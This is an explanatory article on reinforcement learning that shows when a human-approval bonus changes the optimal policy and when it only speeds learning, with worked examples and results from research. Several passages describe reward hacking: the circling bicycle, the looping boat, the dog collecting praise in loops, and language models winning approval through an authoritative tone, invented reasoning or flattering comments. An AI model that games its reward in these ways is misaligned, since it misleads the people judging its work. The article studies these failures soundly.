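# When human approval changes the optimal policy and when it only speeds learning

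## Task reward, human approval and the optimal policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Designers supply the reward instead of writing out the correct moves, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to collect more of it. Engineers have used the method to teach programs to play backgammon and robots to walk, and it is now a standard stage in training language models.

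The task reward that designers care about is often rare. A robot in a maze may wander for hours before it reaches the exit and receives any reward. So designers add a second number, an approval signal, which records how much a person (or a model trained on people's judgements) likes what the system has just done. They hope that approval will guide learning while the task reward still determines which behaviour is best. This sometimes works, but in other cases the combined reward has a different best behaviour from the task reward alone, and enough training will produce a system that pursues a goal nobody chose.

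### States, actions and values

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as its introductory example. At each step the thermostat reads a *state*, the current temperature, and takes an *action*, turning the heater on or off. It then receives a *reward*, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the 70°F target and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state, such as "on below 70°, off otherwise". A policy can also involve chance, such as turning the heater on 60% of the time. Training starts with a nearly random policy, so the temperature fluctuates. Actions that lead to more reward gradually become more likely.

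What the thermostat should maximise is the whole stream of rewards to come. The *return* adds them up:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when γ is close to 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

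Two further quantities measure how good a situation is. The *state value* V is the expected return from a state onwards under some policy. The *action value* Q is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that the thermostat can hold a room at 70° indefinitely, that one step of heating lifts a 65° room to 70°, and that without heating a 65° room stays at 65°. Under the best policy, with γ = 0.9:

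- V(70°) = 10, from the sum above.
- Q(65°, on) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
- Q(65°, off) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the thermostat wastes a step and then heats the room after all.

The value of the cold room is the Q of its best action, so V(65°) = 10. An action's *advantage* is its Q minus the best Q in the same state. Here the advantage is 0 for heating and −1 for leaving the heater off.

An *optimal policy* is one whose value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, notes that at least one such policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. There may be several, since two actions can tie, so we should ask whether adding an approval signal changes the set of optimal policies. If the set stays the same, the signal has the property of *policy invariance*.

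### When approval changes the best action

The designer trains the learner on R + βH, where R is the task reward, H is the approval signal and β is the *approval weight*. For example, a learner might choose once between two actions, after which the episode ends. Action A has a task return of 10 and gets no approval. Action B has a task return of 8 and an approval of 3.

| Approval weight β | Score of A | Score of B | Best action |
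|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | A |
| 2/3 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | B |

B becomes better than A when 8 + 3β > 10, or β > 2/3. At exactly 2/3, A and B are both optimal, so policy invariance has already failed. Below 2/3, A remains the best action, and the approval signal can change only how quickly the learner finds it.

In this example, human approval slows the search. If the scores are noisy, the number of trials a learner needs to tell two averages apart grows roughly with one over the square of the gap between them. At β = 0.5 the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, so the learner needs about sixteen times as many trials. If the trainer had given the 3 points to A instead, the gap at β = 0.5 would be 3.5, the learner would need about a third as many trials as with the original gap of 2, and no positive β could make B the better choice.

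The same arithmetic covers longer tasks, because returns are sums. The expected return of any policy under R + βH is its task return plus β times its approval return. Compare a task-optimal policy with a rival that collects more approval. The rival wins once

β > (task return lost) / (approval return gained),

which is (10 − 8)/(3 − 0) = 2/3 here. With many rivals, the threshold that matters is the smallest of these ratios. Anyone can work that out for two actions. For a system that can write any answer to any question it is hopeless to compute, since it takes only one bad answer that people happen to like a great deal to bring the threshold down.

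In tasks with many steps, approval also adds up over time, so a trainer can change the optimal policy without favoring any action over another. Suppose a trainer gives the thermostat the same encouraging score c at every step, whatever it does. If the thermostat runs forever, every state value rises by βc/(1 − γ) and the optimal policy stays the same. But suppose the trainer does the same for an agent in a maze, where the usual task reward is −1 for each step before escape. With β = 1 and a score of +2 per step, each step inside the maze has a net reward of +1, so the best policy is never to leave.

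In their 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one family of bonuses, known as potential-based shaping, can be added to the reward for any task without changing the optimal policy.

### Three policies that are easy to confuse

Statements such as "the approval signal changed what the system does" can refer to quite different things, and it helps to give each its own name:

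- The *task-optimal policy* has the highest expected return under the task reward alone.
- The *combined optimum* has the highest expected return under task reward plus weighted approval.
- The *trained policy* is whatever the system actually does when training stops.

The trained policy is rarely optimal for any objective. According to Sutton and Barto's chapter, backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so computing its optimal values exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. TD-Gammon, a program that learned to play backgammon with exceptional skill, may still choose badly in a large fraction of the game's positions, as long as those positions never come up against experts.

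So approval can change the trained policy while the optimal policy for the combined reward stays the same as for the task reward alone. Designers usually want this effect, and some theory supports it. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) analyses a learning algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. If the algorithm also uses a good *shaping term* (an extra reward meant to speed up learning), it can ignore large parts of the state space. The paper proves that it then reaches the same final performance with less experience. How much less depends on the quality of the shaping term.

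*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes taking shaping terms from a language model's judgements, points out that its invariance theorem describes where learning would settle but not how long that takes. A poor shaping term can steer exploration away from useful states and slow learning without limit, even though the optimal policy is unchanged. Whether the language model's advice helps in practice remains open, since the paper's pilot experiment ran without the shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that the classical guarantees assume a fixed signal, whereas in current systems both the learner and the feedback change during training.

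The two-action example shows that a trained policy can be misleading evidence about whether approval has changed the optimal policy. At β = 0.5, a learner that tries B first, collects 9.5 and stops exploring will keep choosing B. An observer might conclude that approval had corrupted the goal, when A is still the best action and the learner hasn't found it. At β = 1, B is the combined optimum, but a learner that began with A and has had little training may still be choosing A, so the approval signal looks harmless until the learner is trained for longer.

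Approval that changes the optimal policy can still raise the task score that finite training reaches. Suppose A and B are both hard to find, and without approval the learner runs out of time with a task return of 0. If an approval weight of 1 leads the learner to B, its task return is 8, which is below the best possible return but well above 0.

### How language models are trained

A language model first learns to predict the next word or word-fragment in a very large body of text. The classic recipe for turning it into an assistant, as Lambert describes it, comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first train the model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the *preference model* (usually called a reward model in the literature), learns to give each answer a score that predicts their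 choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means about 73%. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started, because the score only approximates what people like and becomes unreliable under too much optimisation. In this setting, the prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action. There is usually no next state and no discounting, so the choice between A and B resembles language-model training more closely than it might seem.

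The other main source of reward is a program that checks the output automatically, such as by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running tests on a piece of code. This is called a *verifiable reward*. Lambert dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the Tülu 3 project of late 2024, which used the method on about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made it famous with R1, a model that it trained at length on reasoning problems before a last stage that mixed verifiable rewards with preference models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that a checking program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit than a learned score does. The guide also acknowledges that a program mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness.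 *RLBFF* (2025), which proposes a way to bridge the two methods, also starts from the premise that a good answer involves more than correctness.

### The task reward is also a choice

In the InstructGPT recipe, the whole reward is the preference model's score minus the drift penalty. There is no separate task reward, so asking whether approval has changed the optimal policy makes no sense until someone names one to compare it with. Verifiable rewards make the comparison easy, but that doesn't mean the automatic check is the real goal and approval distorts it.

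Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, never how. This advice assumes that the reward covers everything the designers want. A reward for winning does so in chess, whereas a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. For most of what people ask of a language model, the reward leaves out some of what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats both preference models and verifiable rewards as compressed substitutes for a richer objective that nobody can write down. A preference model reduces many human values to one number, and training can then exploit surface features that tend to win approval, such as an authoritative tone. A check on the final answer ignores the steps that led to it, so a guess with invented reasoning scores as well as a sound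 derivation. Both can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

Whether a changed optimum is a fault therefore depends on what the task reward left out. Suppose a program can be written in two ways, A and B. A passes ten tests, but nobody can follow its code. B passes eight, and reviewers give it 3 points for readability. If the people who will maintain the program value a point of readability as much as a passed test, B is worth 11 to them and A is worth 10. Weighting approval by β = 1 then correctly moves the optimum from A to B, and the task reward was at fault because it counted only tests. If the reviewers instead gave B those 3 points because of flattering comments at the top of the file, B is worth only 8, and the same β moves the optimum to a program that passes two fewer tests.

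## The bicycle that learned to ride in circles, and the theorem on harmless bonuses

The optimal policy can also change without any flattery. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a program learn to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal at the same time. The program used Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates the action value Q for each state and action. After every step, Sarsa moves the estimate slightly towards the latest reward plus γ times the estimate for the next step. While the program can barely balance, it is unlikely to reach a distant goal by luck.

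Randløv and Alstrøm therefore borrowed shaping from behavioural psychology, in which a trainer rewards rough approximations to the wanted behaviour. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program whenever the bicycle got closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

When the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres and the goal is outside the circle, each lap takes it 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres further away. The program earned reward on the first half of each lap and lost nothing on the second, so it could keep earning reward for as long as the bicycle stayed up.

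Randløv and Alstrøm wrote their approval into a rule in advance rather than praising the bicycle as it rode, but such a rule enters the sum R + βH exactly as a trainer's praise would. They went on to solve the combined task. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later researchers used more advanced learning algorithms instead of shaping, and a single program learned to steer to the target without falling.

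### A loop worth more than the goal

The fault is easier to compute in a corridor. An agent can step towards a goal or away from it. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, with γ = 0.99. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects the bonus at every second step:

0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1/(1 − γ²) = 0.1/0.0199 ≈ 5.0

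Arriving pays 1, once, plus whatever bonuses the agent collects on the way. From ten steps away, the options compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Task return | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 0.91 | 1.87 |
| Steps forward and back where it stands | 0 | 5.03 |
| Walks to one step short of the goal, then steps back and forth there | 0 | 5.41 |

The best policy under the combined reward is to walk almost to the goal and then shuttle back and forth there, because walking toward the goal earns the bonus at every step and shuttling earns it only at every second step. If the bicycle's case is similar, circling the starting point was not the best policy under Randløv and Alstrøm's reward either. The program had found a loop that earned reward and stayed in it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the bicycle as circling the goal. This differs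 from the 1998 paper's account but is closer to what a perfect learner would have done.

A smaller bonus would have been safe in this corridor. One step from the goal, arriving returns 1 + b for a bonus of size b, and shuttling forever returns bγ/(1 − γ²), or about 49.7b at γ = 0.99. Shuttling returns more once b exceeds about 0.0205. With γ = 0.999 the limit drops to about 0.002, and with no discounting no positive bonus is safe, because the total from shuttling grows without limit. The designer would have to know the corridor, the discount factor and the size of the final reward to choose a safe bonus.

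A penalty for each step doesn't remove the problem either. In an example from *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an agent moves along a row of states, loses 1 at every step and receives 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so with no discounting the agent does better by going back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal.

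The same thing happened in Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. DeepMind (2020) explained that this reward changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

### Why a potential leaves the optimum alone

Ng, Harada and Russell traced such failures to the form of the bonus, and found a form that avoids them whatever its size. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds

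F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this bonus is optimal without it, and the other way round. It holds for any choice of Φ, including a foolish one.

Potential is like height on a hillside. With γ = 1, the bonus for each move is the change in height, so a walker who returns to the starting point has a total bonus of zero, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) formalizes this analogy and treats potential shaping as the counterpart of a gradient.

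The proof only needs addition. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens at every later state. After n steps only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The agent's total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it started.

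Now let the agent start in state s, take action a and then follow any fixed policy. Its return with the bonus is its old return minus Φ(s). Writing Q′ for the action value with the bonus,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in state s loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions, including ties, stays the same. Each action's advantage is also unchanged. Because the identity holds for every policy, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return without the bonus also falls 0.1 short with it.

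The same identity also follows from the Bellman equation, which sets the optimal Q of an action equal to the expected value of its immediate reward plus γ times the best Q in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, with Q − Φ in place of Q. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ is the optimal action value of the new task.

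Back in the corridor, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps to the goal, so that the goal has potential 0. A step from distance 2 to distance 1 now earns 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.2 = 0.101. The step back costs 0.098. An agent that starts at distance 2 and shuttles forever collects

(0.101 − 0.99 × 0.098)/(1 − 0.99²) = 0.00398/0.0199 = 0.2

The loop still earns a small bonus of 0.2, but this is harmless because every policy that starts at distance 2 collects the same amount, −Φ(2). The bonus raises the value of walking to the goal from 0.99 to 1.19 and the value of shuttling from 0 to 0.2, so walking is still better by 0.99.

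### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that only bonuses with the potential form are safe in every environment. Any other bonus changes the optimal policy for some combination of environment and task reward. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also harmless, but that isn't a bonus.)

The bad environment is small enough to build by hand. Let F(s, s′) be any bonus for moving from s to s′, and pick an end state E where rewards stop. Define Φ(s) as −F(s, E), the bonus for going straight to the end with its sign reversed, and let Φ(E) be 0. If F(s, s′) equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every pair of states, F was potential-based all along. Otherwise some pair misses the formula by an amount Δ:

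F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + Δ

Suppose state s has two routes to E, one direct and one through s′. The bonus on the direct route is F(s, E) = −Φ(s), and the bonus on the detour is F(s, s′) + γF(s′, E) = −Φ(s) + Δ. If Δ is positive, suppose the direct route has a task reward of Δ/2 and the detour has none. The direct route is then better by Δ/2 on task reward alone, but adding the bonus makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, putting a task reward of −Δ/2 on the first step of the detour instead makes the detour task-optimal, and adding the bonus makes the direct route better.

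This construction reveals a second fault in the corridor's original bonus, unrelated to loops. One long stride to the goal earns a bonus of 0.1. Two shorter steps earn 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.199, so Δ is 0.099. Suppose the long stride also earns a task reward of 0.05 and the two short steps earn none. The short steps then total 0.199 and the long stride 0.15, so the agent picks the wrong route even though it cannot turn round.

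The necessity result means only that a bonus without the potential form fails in at least one environment, which may not be the designer's. In the corridor, for example, the bonus of 0.02 lacks this form but does no harm.

Knowing more about the environment therefore widens the choice, though partial knowledge may not be enough. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that potential shaping remains the only safe bonus even for a designer with certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead from state to state. At the other extreme is a task that the designer knows completely. Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), characterise the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The condition follows from the Bellman equation. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when every state s can receive a number ψ(s) such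 that, for every action,

expected value of R′ + γψ(s′) ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the task-optimal actions and for no others. The number ψ(s) is the optimal state value under R′. Put in terms of advantage, every action that was best must still score zero, and every other action must score below zero, by any amount at all.

This allows far more than potentials do. For example, a designer could subtract a thousand points for every bad action. But the designer would have to know which actions are bad in each state, and someone who knows that has little need for a learning algorithm. Potential-based shaping is attractive because it is safe to use without that knowledge.

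### Where an episode ends

The proof dropped the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) on the grounds that it approaches zero as n grows, but an episode that ends after a few steps is too short for the term to shrink much.

Suppose an agent chooses between two exits. Exit X has a task reward of 1 and exit Y has 0.8. The designer gives X a potential of 0 and Y a potential of 0.5. Leaving by Y then earns an extra 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, for a total of 1.295 against 1 for X, and the optimum has moved. (Both totals also lose the potential of the starting state, which makes no difference to the choice.)

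This cannot happen in the theorem's setting, where an episode with discounting never ends. The agent stays in the end state forever and loses 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005 at every step, and these discounted losses add up to exactly the 0.495 it gained on arrival. In a training program, the episode stops at the exit, so the agent keeps the 0.495. Marek Grześ analysed this problem for episodic learning in 2017. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when it ends only because time ran out. Otherwise the agent can gain reward by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

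Without discounting, the identity Q′ = Q − Φ also requires the end state to have a potential of zero, but the ranking of policies can stay the same even if it doesn't. In Ng, Harada and Russell's row of states, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward and back now gives a total reward of (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, so the agent no longer gains by looping. The 9 at the goal doesn't change the ranking because there is only one end state, and every policy that reaches it receives the same 9.

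The end condition also explains why constant encouragement left the thermostat's optimal policy alone but kept the agent in the maze. A reward of c at every step is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This holds for the thermostat because it runs forever. In a maze with an exit, the potential must be zero at the exit, so the agent should receive a final reward of c/(1 − γ) for leaving. With c = 2 and γ = 0.99, that is 200 points. The agent stays in the maze because a trainer who gives 2 points a step and stops when it escapes omits this final reward.

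### Potentials that change during training

Human approval rarely stays fixed, and a designer may want to revise Φ as training goes on. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012 by letting the potential depend on time as well as state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the moment the agent arrived in s and t′ the moment it arrived in s′. The terms cancel as before, as long as the program subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves a state that it used when the agent arrived. Suppose a state has a potential of 3 when the agent arrives, which adds 2.97 to its reward, and the designer's program lowers the potential to 2 before the agent leaves. If the program then subtracts the new value, the agent gains 0.97 just by visiting the state. If the potential rises back to 3 before each visit, the agent can collect this gain repeatedly by returning to the state,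 as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

Modern training software adds places where the cancellation can break. Bahrpeyma's survey examines three of them: replay buffers, bootstrapped critics and reward normalisation.

- A replay buffer is a store of past experience that the learner trains on repeatedly. If the program saved each bonus as a number, old bonuses from an old potential sit next to new ones, and the two sets need not cancel.
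- A bootstrapped critic is a network that estimates values and learns partly from its own estimates. Whenever Φ changes, the correct values Q − Φ change too, and the critic has to catch up.
- Reward normalisation rescales rewards to a standard range. Dividing by a fixed positive number is harmless. Subtracting the average reward from every step amounts to a constant payment or charge, which can change the optimum in any task that the agent can end early.

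None of this contradicts the theorem, because in each case the learner no longer trains on the reward in the formula.

### Bonuses that language models write

Designers now often ask a language model to write the bonus as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this mainly on small grid puzzles, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They state that these bonuses do not guarantee policy invariance. The code may include penalties for standing still, and it need not multiply the new state's potential by γ.

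Leaving out γ changes each bonus only slightly, but it can reverse which choice is best. Suppose an agent stands next to a goal worth 1, in a state with potential 2, and may wait there indefinitely. With the correct formula and γ = 0.99, waiting earns −0.02 a step, for a discounted total of −2 if the agent waits forever. Arriving earns 1 − 2 = −1, so it is better by 1, as it was without the bonus. If the code uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, waiting earns 0 and arriving still earns −1, so the optimal policy is to wait forever.

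One-time bonuses are safer than repeated ones because an agent cannot collect them in a loop, but Wang and colleagues point out that they can still change which path is best. For example, an agent might get a bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key in a room where the door is already open. Walking straight to the goal takes ten steps and returns 0.91. Fetching the key on the fifth step and reaching the goal on the twentieth returns 0.19 from the key and 0.83 from the goal, or 1.02 in total, so the agent should fetch a key it doesn't need. If the 0.2 were instead a potential for holding the key, the agent would lose 0.002 for each step it carried the key and 0.2 on finishing, and it would gain nothing from the detour.

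Even without a guarantee, such a bonus can be worth using when agents learn almost nothing from the task reward alone. On the puzzle DoorKey-8×8, agents without a bonus succeeded 2.3% of the time. With a bonus that the language model had revised after seeing diagnostics from short trial runs, they succeeded 97.6% of the time.

The first-draft bonuses lowered success rates on easier puzzles. On DoorKey-5×5, success fell from 99.8% without a bonus to 85.3% with one, and on LavaGap, where the agent must avoid lava, it fell from 64.4% to 38.2%. These are averages over ten runs that varied a great deal. The bonus may have changed the optimal policy or only made it harder to find. Either would lower the trained policy's success rate, so these results can't distinguish between them.

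The diagnostics have the same difficulty. One raises a warning when the average reward with the bonus exceeds 0.5 while fewer than 20% of attempts succeed. The circling bicycle would probably have set it off, but so could an agent that collects honest hints and hasn't yet learned the last step. Wang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking. When they gave the first-draft and revised versions the same detailed instructions, the benefit of revision depended on the task and the language model. None of the six comparisons stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

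### The same optimum, sooner or later

Even a perfect potential-based bonus changes only how a learner reaches the optimal policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that adding the bonus is equivalent to starting with Φ(s) added to the learner's estimate of every action in state s. Given the same experience, a learner with the bonus and one with only the task reward and these adjusted starting estimates make the same updates throughout training. If both choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as most learners do, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

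The corridor shows this after a single step. Φ is again −0.1 per step of distance, and the learner moves each estimate halfway towards its new target. At distance 2, a learner that receives the bonus starts with both estimates at 0. Trying a step forward raises its estimate for that step to 0.0505, and trying a step back lowers the other to −0.0485. A learner without the bonus starts with both at −0.2, and the same two trials change them to −0.1495 and −0.2485. In both cases, the forward estimate ends up 0.099 higher. A learner with neither the bonus nor the special starting values would keep both estimates at 0 until it reached the goal by chance.

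A potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. The ideal guess is the optimal state value V. Then Q′ = Q − V, which is the advantage, and the learner can take the action with the highest immediate reward, including the bonus, because the potential already accounts for future rewards.

V is unknown before training, but a rough estimate may be easy to write down. Ng, Harada and Russell tried this on a grid where each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and also tested half that estimate. In a harder grid, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential reflected how many it had picked up.

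A poorly chosen potential slows learning. Suppose a designer gives a dead end a potential of 10, when the best action there is to leave, which is worth 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the learner behaves as if its initial estimate for waiting in the dead end were 10. Waiting earns no task reward, so each attempt moves the estimate towards 0.99 times itself. If the learner moves a tenth of the way each time, the estimate falls by 0.1% per attempt and takes about 2,300 attempts to drop from 10 to 1. Until then, a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate will keep waiting. If the designer ends training after 2,000 attempts, the agent will still stay in the dead end, even though the bonus did not change the optimal policy.

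## Dog trainers whose praise could be collected in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm set their bonus before training began, so nobody could withdraw it when the bicycle started to circle. A person who watches a learner and responds to each move could, in principle, notice a loop and stop rewarding it. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people give praise that a learner could collect in a loop, and whether they stop after watching the learner for a while.

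### The garden path

A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog should avoid. The correct route is therefore up, up, right, right. After each move, the trainer sets a slider that runs from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing (0) and praise to a few treats (+1).

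Ho and colleagues compared two models of how a trainer might expect the dog to learn from responses. A reward-maximising learner treats each response as a reward and tries to collect as much as possible over time. An action-feedback learner reads a positive response as marking a move right and a negative one as marking it wrong, and makes the moves marked right. If the learner considers only the next response, the two behave identically. They can behave differently when the trainer's responses contain a *positive cycle*, a loop of moves that returns to its start with a net gain in reward.

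A trainer can easily create such a cycle by accident. Suppose the trainer praises every step along the path towards the house and every step out of the garden (+0.5), gives treats for entering the house (+1), and scolds everything else (−0.5). The dog can go up, up and right, then return to its starting point through the garden by going down, down and left. Each loop earns four praises and two scoldings, a net gain of 1. An action-feedback learner would go straight to the house given the same feedback.

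A shorter loop gives an even higher return. From the middle of the left side, the dog can go up, right, down and left for three praises and one scolding. The net gain is also 1, but the loop takes only four moves. With γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth about 25. If a designer added these responses to a task reward with β = 1, the task reward for entering the house would have to exceed about 24 for the dog to do better by going in.

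In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online responded to 24 separate moves, covering every possible move from every tile. Each move came from a different dog, in random order. Participants' instructions were to teach the dogs to reach the house by the path without help. Around the six-move loop, 36 of the 39 gave net praise, with a mean total of +1.20. About nine in ten also said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so they didn't think the loop was unattractive to a dog.

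Of the 39 trainers, 34 fell into two groups of 17. One group praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, much as the action-feedback model predicts. The other group responded to the kind of tile the dog stepped on, and praised the dog for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the door. Ho and colleagues call this "state training". State training gives a reward-maximiser an even better loop, because it can step back and forth on the path and collect praise on every move. Twelve of these 17 trainers had written before the task that the dog should go to the house, so most of them had understood the goal. Only one of the 39 gave responses that fitted a reward-maximising learner.

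Isolated moves are a somewhat unfair test because the trainer never sees the dog improve. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "game days" and expected a bonus that depended on how well it later performed alone, but the dog was following a script. It began badly, improved, walked the correct route on days six and seven, and walked the six-move loop on day eight. Twenty-four of the trainers still gave net praise around the loop, with a mean total of +0.67. Their praise for correct steps had shrunk over the days but stayed positive, which suggests that some trainers were trying to wean the dog off rewards.

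### More days, and dogs that really learned

If trainers are weaning the dog off praise, the gain from the loop might disappear with time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, repeated the second experiment with 41 people and a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The mean total fell to +0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is somewhat reassuring, but the trainers still praised the correct steps, and a total near zero on one loop doesn't rule out a gain on another.

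The 2019 paper also addressed the concern that the slider may have confused people by mixing shocks and treats, which look like incentives, with scolding and praise, which look like communication. Eighty new trainers used either a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) or a purely verbal one. On the physical scale, 36 of 40 people gave responses with at least one positive cycle, as did 35 of 40 on the verbal scale.

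The most informative experiments replaced the script with programs that learned from each response. In each of three versions, 180 people each trained one of six programs for ten game days. Four of the programs maximised reward, and the other two treated the responses as evaluations of their actions. People taught all six to stay on the path. The two that treated responses as evaluations also learned to enter the house, but the reward-maximisers tended to stay outside and collect praise.

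The reward-maximisers could learn the task. A simulated trainer that punished backward steps and gave a large reward for arriving eventually taught all six programs the whole route, although some learned faster than others. The human trainers, however, did not cut their praise for path steps any further when their dog was exploiting it. In the version where dogs sometimes explored at random, they gave slightly more of this praise to the programs that planned ahead. Those programs learned the full task less well than the ones that learned by trial and error, because planning made them better at finding the loop. When Ho and colleagues replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet, the reward-maximisers again did worse.

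### Why praise resembles an advantage

The trainer praises the dog's first step up the path because it leads towards the house, though the dog hasn't achieved anything yet. This praise already takes the future into account, whereas a reward in the technical sense covers only what happens at that moment, and the learner has to add up the later rewards itself. A learner that treats praise as reward therefore counts the same future again at every step.

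*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues on these grounds that social feedback works best as information about an action's value. In one example, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences, and Allen keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading his work. If he were only maximising praise, he would have no reason to continue.

"Good dog" also usually means that the move was good given where the dog was standing, since even the best move from the far corner of the garden leaves the dog a long way from home. The action value Q is high in good positions and low in bad ones, so it doesn't isolate how good the move was for that position. The advantage does, because it subtracts from Q the value of the best action in the same state.

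### Perfect approval is harmless

Suppose a trainer could report the optimal advantage exactly. Writing Q\* and V\* for values under the best policy and r for the task reward, the action value is the expected r + γV\*(s′). Subtracting V\*(s) gives

A\*(s, a) = expected value of [r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)]

This is the task reward plus a potential-based shaping term whose potential is V\*. If the designer now adds β times this approval to the task reward, the combined reward is, in expectation,

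R + βA\* = (1 + β)R + [γβV\*(s′) − βV\*(s)]

The first part is the task reward times a positive number, which doesn't change how policies rank. The second is a potential-based shaping term with potential βV\*, and Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem shows that such a term doesn't change which policies are optimal. The potential is zero where an episode ends, as it should be, because no reward follows. Working with expected values is enough because a policy's expected return depends only on them. The optimal policies therefore stay the same for every positive β.

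The optimal action values become Q\* + βA\*. The best action keeps its old value, and every other action loses β times its shortfall from the best. In the 65° room with β = 1, heating stays at 10 and leaving the heater off drops from 9 to 8. This doubles the gap between them, so a learner with noisy scores needs about a quarter as many trials to tell the two apart, provided the approval adds no noise.

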